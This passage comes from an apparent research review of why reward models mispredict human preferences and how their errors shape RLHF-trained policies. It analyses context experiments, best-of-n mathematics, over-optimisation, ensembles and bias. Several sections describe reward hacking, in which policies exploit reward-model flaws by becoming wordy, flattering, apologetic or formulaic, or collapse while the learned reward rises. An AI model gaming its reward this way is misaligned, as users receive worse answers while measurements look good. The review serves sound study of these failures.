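Luo and colleagues also prove that finding every flipped label gets harder as a dataset grows. To find them all among n pairs, the margins must be around log n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. At that margin, only about one annotator in 10,000 would disagree with the majority. If the margins of a fixed share of pairs stay small, the chance of finding every flip approaches zero as the dataset grows.

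Correcting labels can still improve training, even if the method misses some errors. Luo's team flipped 10 to 30 percent of the labels in a set of preference pairs, then trained a language model directly on the pairs. Their method reduced the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicted, or reversed those labels. The model's win rate against other responses did not fall as the team flipped more labels. But the team flipped these labels deliberately, whereas many contradicted labels in ordinary data may reflect what the annotators actually preferred.

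## Whether supplying the missing context raises accuracy

If reward models score badly because preferences depend on facts missing from the text, supplying those facts should make people agree more often about which response is better and help models predict their choices more accurately. If the cause is random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, the added facts should do neither, because people make such slips regardless of the context provided.

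If supplying the missing context doesn't raise a reward model's accuracy, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have the right facts but be unable to use them. A rise in accuracy can also be misleading if the added context gives the answer away. Both problems occur in the experiments run so far.

### Follow-up questions attached to vague prompts

A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person asking has high blood pressure. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (*Contextualized Evaluations*, 2024) tested whether such facts make evaluators agree. They took 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models and asked three language models which questions needed more context. All three agreed on 1,881.

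The models then wrote follow-up questions with possible answers. For a question about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the follow-ups covered the budget and the traveller's companions. GPT-4o picked one answer to each follow-up, which gave each original question a consistent description of an imaginary user, averaging about nine facts. People checked the follow-ups for 154 of the original questions and considered about 76 percent of those follow-ups important.

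Human evaluators compared responses from three pairs of language models, with the option of a tie, in three conditions:

1. Nobody had the context.
2. The evaluators had the context, but the models had written their responses without it.
3. Both the models and the evaluators had the context.

Each condition had 100 comparisons per pair of models, and three people judged each comparison. The team measured agreement as the share of verdicts that matched the most common verdict on the same comparison. Agreement was 66 to 71 percent in the first condition, 71 to 75 percent in the second and 74 to 76 percent in the third. The only statistically significant increase by the team's test was 8.7 points, for the pair Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in the third condition.

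As with the graphic designers' votes, these percentages are inflated because each verdict counts towards its own majority. Three people voting at random would score about 69 percent if each declared a tie a tenth of the time. The team doesn't report how often two evaluators agreed, but its figures are detailed enough to work it out:

| Condition (300 comparisons each) | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed | Two evaluators agree |
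|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 77 | 170 | 53 | 45% |
| Context for the evaluators only | 93 | 175 | 32 | 50% |
| Context for models and evaluators | 107 | 161 | 32 | 54% |

Two people voting at random would agree 36 to 42 percent of the time if they declared ties in 10 to 20 percent of cases. Without context, then, the evaluators agreed only slightly more often than chance. Giving them the context raised agreement by about 6 points, roughly twice the standard error, and letting the models use it too added another 3.

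Part of the increase may come from the procedure. Evaluators who had the context checked each response against each fact before choosing between the responses. A shared checklist could make people agree more even if a real user wouldn't care about the items on it. Because the users were imaginary, the experiment also can't show whether context helps anyone predict what a particular person prefers.

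Context also changed which model won. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won by majority vote of the human evaluators. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | No context | Context for the evaluators only | Context for models and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
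| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

Two of the three rankings reversed, but only when the models had written new responses for the context. The evaluators were then comparing different texts, so GPT-4o and Gemma may have won because they adapted better to the context. On the original responses, none of the human evaluators' rankings reversed, although Claude's lead shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties became more common.

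AI judges reacted more strongly to the added context. With it, they reversed the rankings of GPT-4o and Gemini and of Gemma and Jamba even on the original responses, and their agreement rose by 8 to 11 points. But they had been instructed to prefer the response that incorporated more of the context, which would make them agree with each other even if a user would judge differently. Malaviya and colleagues similarly suggest that AI judges reacted more strongly because they systematically check whether a response meets each stated constraint.

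With context, evaluators also cited surface qualities such as style, tone or length less often in their written reasons, a drop of 5 to 7 percentage points. This fits the idea that people rely on such qualities when they don't know what the user needs.

Extra context can also lower agreement. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judged responses to coding prompts from the point of view of an assigned user. They agreed 94 percent of the time on the original prompts, but only 40 percent on versions that included the user's requirements. The samples were tiny, and the researchers attribute the drop to the longer prompts and responses, which were harder to judge. The result still suggests that a fuller description, while more informative, gives people more to consider.

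### Pairs whose better response depends on the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the second prediction, about models, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses along with two contexts for each pair, each favouring a different response. In one example, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response covering nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while the one covering benefits to the pizza industry is better for a student in a business competition.

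No model can do better than chance on these pairs without the missing context, which the team supplied in two forms. A criterion states in a sentence what the response should do, such as use verified nutritional facts. A scenario describes the user's situation, from which the model must work out what matters.

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
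| UltraRM-13B | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, trained further on such pairs | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| The researchers, on 100 pairs of each kind | – | 97% | 95% |

Ordinary scalar reward models can therefore use context they weren't trained to expect. They do this less well when they must infer the criterion from a situation, but further training removes most of that weakness. The size of the gains is weak evidence about everyday data, though, because GPT-4 Turbo filtered out any pair where the context didn't clearly determine which response was better. On another team's less filtered benchmark, context raised existing models' accuracy from about 50 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

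The models also sometimes ignored the context. In one test, Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction that the response should be a bad example and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would usually give a lower score to the response users had preferred. RM-Mistral-7B still scored that response higher 65 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo did better, at 39 percent, but still fell far short of fully reversing its ratings.

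An inequality in the paper separates the two ways a prediction can fail. Let d be the true margin between two responses for a user in a particular context. Let m(c) be the margin that a model predicts when it has that context, and m(g) the margin it predicts when it has to guess the context. Then

|d − m(g)| ≤ |d − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model has the context, and the second is the error added by inferring the wrong context. Suppose a hurried shopper prefers the short necklace answer by a margin of 2. When the model's input mentions the hurry, it scores the short answer 1.5 ahead. Without that information, it scores the short answer 1 behind, as it would for an unhurried shopper, so its error is 3. Supplying the context removes 2.5 of that error, and the other 0.5 remains until the model learns to use the context properly.

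Pitis and colleagues point out that the division depends on what counts as context. If the context is "the preferred response is the short one", any model can use it perfectly, but only someone who already knows the choice can supply it. This matters for their other experiment on the Chatbot Arena votes, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a likely criterion for each vote because nobody had recorded what the users needed. GPT-4 Turbo received only the prompt and the two responses in one version, and also received the user's choice in the other.

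| Model | No context | Criterion guessed from the text | Criterion guessed from the text and the user's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 79.3% | 85.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, trained further | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 78.8% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |

Criteria guessed from the text raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points across the nine models tested. These criteria contain no facts the models couldn't already read, so any gain must come from better use of the text. Criteria based on the vote raised accuracy much more, but they reveal which response the user chose. The synthetic pairs show that GPT-4 Turbo can write a reasonable criterion in favour of either of two responses, so it could presumably have justified a mistaken vote just as well as a considered one.

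A person's earlier choices are a fairer source of context. The team wrote profiles of five imaginary users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. The further-trained reward model predicted 53 percent of these choices without a profile and 80 percent with the full profile. Its accuracy was 76 percent with a profile inferred from 32 of the user's choices, and 64 percent with one inferred from only two. Real people are less consistent than a language model imitating them, so these figures probably overstate how accurate the model would be for real users.

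### Responses written to satisfy or avoid a user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between models with and without context. Each of its 2,830 questions, on the arts, lifestyle and society, comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of what the user wants the answer to cover. Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response 72.4 to 75.9 percent of the time, depending on the subject. With the list, it was right 97.8 to 99.1 percent of the time.

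Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, the "chosen" one with instructions to meet the criteria and the "rejected" one with instructions to avoid them. No user chose between them, so the near-perfect score shows only that the model can recognise which of its own responses followed the list. Ma and colleagues reasonably take it as evidence that their pairs are clear and consistent. It can't show how well the same criteria would predict a real user's preference, so the difference of more than 20 points doesn't establish how much missing context lowers accuracy on real preferences.

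The score without context has a different problem. The team says the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user, but its human annotators also rated the rejected ones lower for general quality. The ranges cover the three subjects, and the ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
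| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| The user's own criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

A model can therefore beat chance by picking the answer that would be better for any user. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores to overlap between personal criteria and common sense. For instance, one user wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most readers would expect a good answer to their question to include.

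The two kinds of response also differ in style. A simple classifier trained on these pairs told them apart 61 to 65 percent of the time, using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of". Reward models probably don't depend much on these differences, since rewording every response changed their accuracy by at most about two points.

A deployed assistant would rarely have a list of the user's criteria, but it might have the user's history. General reward models became less accurate when given the ten most relevant of the user's earlier posts. They had not learned to infer from old questions what the user would want from the answer to a new one. The team then trained a separate model to turn the question and the history into a list of likely criteria. With those lists, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than without any user information.

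Training reward models with a summary of the user in their input had mixed effects. The tests covered five methods on three subjects, giving 15 results for each of two base models. Summaries raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 results for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its average across all 15 rose by 2 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy in only 5 of 15, and the average fell by 1 point. The best score with a summary was 70.5 percent, slightly below the 71.2 percent that one of the smaller models reached without a summary.

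### People judging answers to their own questions

The experiments so far used imaginary users or invented preferences, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used real people and their own preferences. Its 87 participants took questions from their ChatGPT histories and built a profile of personal memories, such as habits, tastes and events from the past month. For each question, a language model wrote one response given nine relevant memories and another given none. The participant then chose between them, already knowing the personal context behind the question.

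If missing context were the only problem, the annotators should have been very consistent. Ten of them judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The sample is small, and the true overall rate could easily be from 57 to 79 percent. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, since a person who asks how to spread three films over the week may want a different answer three days later. Some users may have moved to "about the same" without reversing their choice. Even so, roughly a quarter of strong preferences had changed three days later, although the user had all the context both times.

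If users make the same choice again 68 percent of the time, the formula for repeated choices implies that a model that knows each user's lasting tastes has a maximum accuracy between 68 and 80 percent. If they do so 73.9 percent of the time, the maximum is between 74 and 85 percent.

The participants didn't consistently prefer the personalised responses. With ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, they preferred the response with memories 39 percent of the time and the one without 42 percent, and rated the rest about the same. Telling the model to use memories only when they would clearly help changed the split to 43 to 41, and telling it to personalise wherever possible changed it to 35 to 49. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The personalised response scheduled the work around noon, when the participant is usually most productive, but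 the participant found the general response much better.

The team then tested how well a reward model and an AI judge could predict the 291 strong preferences. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which had predicted 77.3 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes in Liu and colleagues' work. The AI judge was GPT-5.2.

| Predictor | Accuracy | How often it picked the response with memories (users: 45%) |
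|---|---|---|
| Always picking the response without memories | 55.0% | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 without the memories | 58.8% | 20% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 with the memories | 52.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 with the memories | 58.1% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 with the memories and explicit criteria | 59.6% | – |
| Model trained on such judgments | 72.8% | – |

Giving the reward model the user's memories lowered its accuracy by six points. The model went from mostly rejecting the personalised responses to choosing them four times out of five. It apparently gave higher scores to responses that mentioned the user's life at all, while users cared whether the mention was useful.

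The trained model did much better with the same information. It is a weighted sum of 12 features, with weights learned from other participants' choices. The number of headings and the length of the response had the largest weights. Three features concerned the memories: how relevant they were to the question, whether they justified the response's assumptions about the user, and whether the response assumed too much.

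Most of the model's advantage over Skywork comes from features of the responses rather than information about the user. With only the nine response features, the model scored 67.0 percent, eight points above Skywork's better result. Adding the three memory features raised this to 72.8 percent, a gain of about 17 pairs out of 291. Part of the 67 percent may reflect which language model wrote the responses. Participants usually preferred Gemini's responses without memories and Claude's with them, and a rule that always picked the more popular version for each of the three language models, with or without memories, would score 64 percent.

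The team describes the model's 72.8 percent accuracy as approaching the 73.9 percent rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. But the ceiling on accuracy could be as high as 85 percent, so a better model might still gain up to 12 points.

### How much of the error context can explain

In the memory study, among people who had all the context and stated a strong preference, the model that used only features of the responses was wrong 33 percent of the time. With an accuracy ceiling of 74 to 85 percent, roughly 15 to 26 of those 33 points would remain even for a model with perfect information about the user's lasting tastes. The other 7 to 18 points are avoidable, and adding the memory features removed about 6 of them. These numbers are based on 46 repeated judgments. Better context might remove more errors, since nine short memories can't contain everything relevant about a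 person.

The gain of about 6 points is similar to the rise in human agreement when Malaviya and colleagues gave evaluators context for the same kind of responses. Both teams selected cases where context should matter. Only about half the questions Malaviya's team started with needed context, and the memory study kept the 15 pairs per person with the largest differences due to memories. The same context would probably add less on an unselected set of preference pairs. The far larger gains, from 50 to 98 percent and from 76 to 99 percent, came from pairs where the context had determined the right answer in advance.

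Giving a model the context does not automatically raise its accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2 became less accurate when it received the memories, as did the reward models that Ma and colleagues tested when they received raw histories. RM-Mistral-7B scored 86.7 percent on Pitis's synthetic pairs when every pair came with the criterion, and training it to use such criteria added 12 points.

People have a milder version of this difficulty. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators read 400 situations in which an assistant remembered something about a user's preferences. They agreed 99 percent of the time on whether the preference applied, but only 62 percent of the time on exactly which replies were acceptable. Matching a whole set of replies is harder than picking one of two responses, so the 62 percent isn't comparable to the agreement rates for preference pairs. Still, the annotators often disagreed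 about what a good reply would be, even though they had the same facts and almost always agreed on whether those facts were relevant.

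## What a weak reward model does to the model trained on it

A reward model that mispredicts a third of people's choices can still improve a policy, because training combines many scores and unrelated errors tend to cancel. How much the policy improves depends on why the predictions fail. If the test labels are wrong, the reward model is better than its measured accuracy. If the reward model has learned to favour something people don't care about, the policy will learn to produce more of it.

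### What 65 percent accuracy is worth

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A response's true reward is the value the user places on it, and its learned reward is the reward model's score. If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations above the average, the gain from picking the best of 16 can be calculated in three steps.

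1. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in learned reward also have a correlation of r.
2. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. For normal variables, the probability of this is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

3. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is 1.77 standard deviations above the average, on average. The chosen response therefore has an expected learned reward of 1.77 and an expected true reward of 1.77 × r.

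An accuracy of 65 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.45 and a gain of 0.80 standard deviations.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with the true reward | Gain from the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Weak reward models are more useful than their accuracy suggests. A reward model with 65 percent accuracy is only 30 percent of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, but it provides 45 percent of the possible gain.

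That assumes the model gets 65 percent of actual preferences right. If random mistakes have flipped a quarter of the test labels, the model's true accuracy is 80 percent and the gain is 1.43. The next table compares the four explanations for the same measured score.

| Why the reward model scores 65% | Gain from the best of 16 | Gain still available |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the test labels are flipped | 1.43 | 0.34 |
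| People have no preference on half the prompts | 1.43 on the other half | 0.34 on the other half |
| The model captures only what users have in common | 0.80 for the average user | 0.96, by knowing the user |
| The model misses part of what the text contains | 0.80 | 0.96, by using the text better |

The third row is an extreme case. If the reward model captured everything that users have in common and still scored 65 percent, two users would agree only 57 percent of the time, which is lower than most measured agreement rates.

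All these figures depend on the test pairs resembling the responses the policy writes. They also depend on the reward model's errors being unrelated to anything the policy can exploit, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

### When more optimisation makes the policy worse

If a reward model's errors were independent, choosing from more responses would always help. A model with 65 percent accuracy picking from about 700 responses would do as well as one with 80 percent accuracy picking from 16. But real errors follow patterns. If a reward model overrates long answers, its pick from 700 is likely to be a very long one. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls.

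Researchers usually study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because people can't score millions of responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2024) labelled preference pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The much smaller reward models they trained on these labels reached 60 to 75 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. They then used these models to train a policy or to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, and scored the results with the gold model.

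Optimising against a single reward model led to over-optimisation. The team then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed, prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken model can raise the average. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

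This is evidence that random label errors harm the results of heavy optimisation more than they harm pairwise accuracy. It also suggests that some of the damage can be avoided without cleaner labels. All five models learned from the same flipped labels, so the errors they disagreed on must have come from chance differences in training.

For reinforcement learning, the team used PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a penalty of 0.2 on departures from the starting policy, which limited performance considerably. With the cautious ensembles, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

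Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in how soon optimising against them lowers the true reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and optimised policies against the other nine. With one model as the true reward, heavier selection caused almost no decline in that reward, but with another, the true reward fell for nearly every model they optimised against, even though the accuracies were similar.

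If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent normal noise, the true reward would rise on average by r² points for every point that the learned reward rises, where r is the correlation between the two. That is 0.21 points at 65 percent accuracy and 0.65 at 80 percent. Some of the measured results were far from this prediction, which indicates that the errors were not independent noise.

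### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

The most direct test used human judgments to evaluate both the reward models and the language models trained with them. In 2024, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model generated 16 responses, and the one the reward model scored highest became the chosen response in a training pair. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

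Of the measures Frick and colleagues computed on human preference data, pairwise accuracy best predicted how much users liked the trained model. The most accurate reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6 percent of the human votes in their test set. The language model trained with it scored 1,216 on the site's rating scale, up from 1,178 before training, so users would prefer the trained version about 55 percent of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked whole language models well but often mispredicted individual votes. Across the nine, how well a reward model ranked language models had almost no relation to the quality of the model trained with it, so accurate rankings don't make up for low accuracy on single pairs.

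Nine reward models and one starting policy are a small sample. Chatbot Arena users also supplied both the test votes and the final verdicts, so matching a bias they share would have counted as success both times.

Other experiments found a looser connection, especially for reinforcement learning:

- Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the policy's performance for best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 for PPO.
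- Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models at picking the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on RewardBench 2. In PPO training with 17 reward models, however, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 percent on the benchmark produced about equally good policies.
- Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained policies for relevance, factuality and completeness, using reward models built on the language model Longformer. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones.

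A reward model's accuracy should predict best-of-n results well, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are and on which responses the policy tends to write.

### What else a good reward model needs

A reward model has to be accurate on the responses that the policy itself writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some written by the policy to be trained and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. The last two columns apply the best-of-16 formula to the trained reward models' accuracies.

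| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Gain predicted from UltraFeedback | Gain predicted from the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% | 1.28 | 0.75 |
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% | 1.29 | 0.48 |

Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. A developer who compared the reward models only on the public test pairs would choose the worst one. A reward model can also become less accurate during training, because the policy starts to write responses that were rare or absent in the preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, therefore concludes that held-out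 accuracy can't guarantee good behaviour after training.

Malik and colleagues also found that policies improved much less when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the top reward models on their benchmark hardly helped. They recommend that developers use a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

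Scores must also differ enough for the policy to learn from them. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues showed this by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100 percent accurate but improved the policy much more slowly than models with 59 to 66 percent accuracy on the same responses.

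This may explain why moderately accurate reward models sometimes outperform more accurate ones. But the advantage is temporary. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped improving the policy sooner, and some began to make it worse.

The effect on the policy also depends on why accuracy is low. When annotators disagree about the responses to a prompt, a well-fitted reward model gives those responses similar scores, so the policy changes little and learns mainly from prompts where annotators agree. This limits the harm if the disagreement is sincere, but if it comes from careless labels, the policy learns more slowly than it could.

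Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors even speed up training. In their simplified model, each response has an internal score that sets its probability, and the score grows at the rate

growth = probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 percent, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The policy's score for the mediocre response then grows about 26 times as fast as its score for the best one, and the policy can stay stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low reward would avoid this. Errors on responses that the policy almost never produces have little effect.

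Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless, and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted how much a language model would improve better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. No accuracy measure computed in advance reliably identified the best reward model for a given language model.

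### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two reward models can be equally accurate but train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by using each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The models matched 65.2 and 65.1 percent of Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena votes, respectively, and differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

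The reasons the two models wrote for their choices suggest why. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list of tips, while the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. A reward model may correctly choose the sympathetic response but give the bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

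Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each human choice and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the reasons failed this check in 62.4 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices and 36.9 percent of Qwen3-14B's.

A weakness of these rates is that nobody asked the users why they voted as they did. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the explanations after being told the result, and its own reasons failed the check only 1.6 percent of the time. Comparing two reward models also leaves other possible causes, such as Qwen3-14B being from the same family as the policy.

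In a more convincing follow-up experiment, the team trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, rewarding one for correct choices and the other only when both the choice and the reasons were correct. Both scored 65.7 percent on the Chatbot Arena votes, but 45.7 percent of the first version's correct choices had bad reasons, compared with 26.9 percent of the second's. Training for good reasons also led to better policies.

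### Errors that everyone shares

Ensembles can only detect errors on which their members disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models on the same human preferences, five from each of five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed. At one size, accuracy on held-out Reddit summaries averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first out of 16 more than half the time, and each scored the other's top-ranked responses much lower than its own.

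Combining reward models from different pretraining runs reduced over-optimisation more than combining models from a single run. But all the reward models shared some errors. However their scores were combined, policies trained for summary quality became too wordy, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

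Errors that all annotators share are even harder to detect, because the test labels contain them too. Suppose annotators can't check facts, and their judgements depend equally on how correct an answer is and how confident it sounds, where the two qualities are unrelated and normally distributed. A reward model that copies these judgements perfectly would score 100 percent on held-out labels but identify the more correct answer only 75 percent of the time. Picking the answer it scores highest out of 16 would raise correctness and confidence by 1.25 standard deviations each. If confident answers tended to be wrong, correctness would rise less or could even fall, and measured accuracy would still be 100 percent.

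High accuracy therefore shows that a reward model predicts what annotators choose, not that it is aligned with what people want. The two are the same only if annotators choose what they would want on reflection.

Benchmark scores can miss some social biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on the original RewardBench. Models with higher scores were also better at recognising safe, moral and ethical answers (rank correlation 0.80). The models then chose between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of a short text. Higher-scoring models were better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37, which could be chance). Of the 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

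Averages hid this pattern. One leading model looked almost neutral overall because its bias toward gender and occupational stereotypes cancelled its bias against racial and religious ones. The positive correlations for race and religion disappeared within families of models built on the same base, so a higher benchmark score may not be what reduces those biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train policies with these reward models, so their results show which biases the models would reward but not how strongly a policy would learn them.

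### How training magnifies a small margin

A slight preference in the reward model can become a nearly fixed habit in the policy. If β is the strength of the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the policy starts equally likely to give the short or the long necklace answer, and 70 percent of annotators prefer the short one, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. With β at 1, the trained policy would give the short answer 70 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it would favour the short answer by about 4,900 to 1. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05, but the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Training also usually stops long before reaching the ideal solution.

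Strong optimisation therefore turns a 70–30 split in preference labels into something close to 100–0 in the model's answers, whatever explains the split. This is what most people want if the minority labels were mistakes, but if they came from people with different needs, those people almost never get the answer they wanted.

### Cleaner labels, and needs mistaken for noise

If annotators' mistakes are the main problem, developers should start with the test set, because carefully relabelling a few hundred pairs can show whether a reward model that scores 65 percent is actually right 65 percent of the time or 80 percent. In the training data, they should first fix errors that consistently favour one kind of response, because adding more data can't average those out.

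A developer can keep doubtful labels and model how the doubt arises. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* changes the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's choice probably reflects their real preference. An annotator who can't judge a technical claim would then have less influence on how the reward model scores it. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the method gave factual accuracy more weight than existing methods did.

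Cleaning the labels risks removing evidence of a minority's needs, because that evidence looks like mistakes. In the college advice example, 20 percent of users need information about the grant. If the developer collects three votes per pair and keeps the majority verdict, only about 10 percent of the final labels favour the grant. With five votes, about 6 percent do. A filter that removes every label contradicting the general pattern would leave no labels favouring the grant.

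A heavily optimised policy would leave out the grant whether or not the labels were cleaned, because most users chose general advice. But the original labels record that one user in five chose differently, which could prompt the developer to find out why. Cleaning the labels removes that evidence and raises measured accuracy.

### Ties, and habits nobody asked for

If people often have no preference, developers should let annotators say so and train the reward model to score such responses equally. The Ties section of RewardBench 2 tests for this by checking whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Malik and colleagues explain that the policy then has more incentive to answer correctly than to settle on one particular correct answer.

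Without such training, a reward model applies patterns learned from other pairs to pairs where people have no preference. In an earlier example, long answers won most of the pairs in which people had a preference, so the reward model favoured long answers by 0.58 for every prompt. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would choose a long answer over a short one by about 330 to 1, even when replying to "Hello".

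Reward models pick up arbitrary habits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that too much training can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even when no measurement shows that it is exploiting the reward model.

Treating disagreement as indifference is harmful if people do care which answer they get. If half the users need a short answer and half need a long one, a developer who sees the pair recorded as a tie will conclude that either answer suits everyone. Half the users will then get the wrong one, and nobody will look for the information that would show which users need which answer.

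Discarding close pairs also removes useful information if annotators disagree on them because of mistakes. Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy at telling the best responses from middling ones was especially informative about PPO results, because training moves the policy towards good responses. Many of those comparisons are likely to be close, so the discarded labels may be the most useful ones for training a strong policy.

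### Context, and chance mistaken for taste

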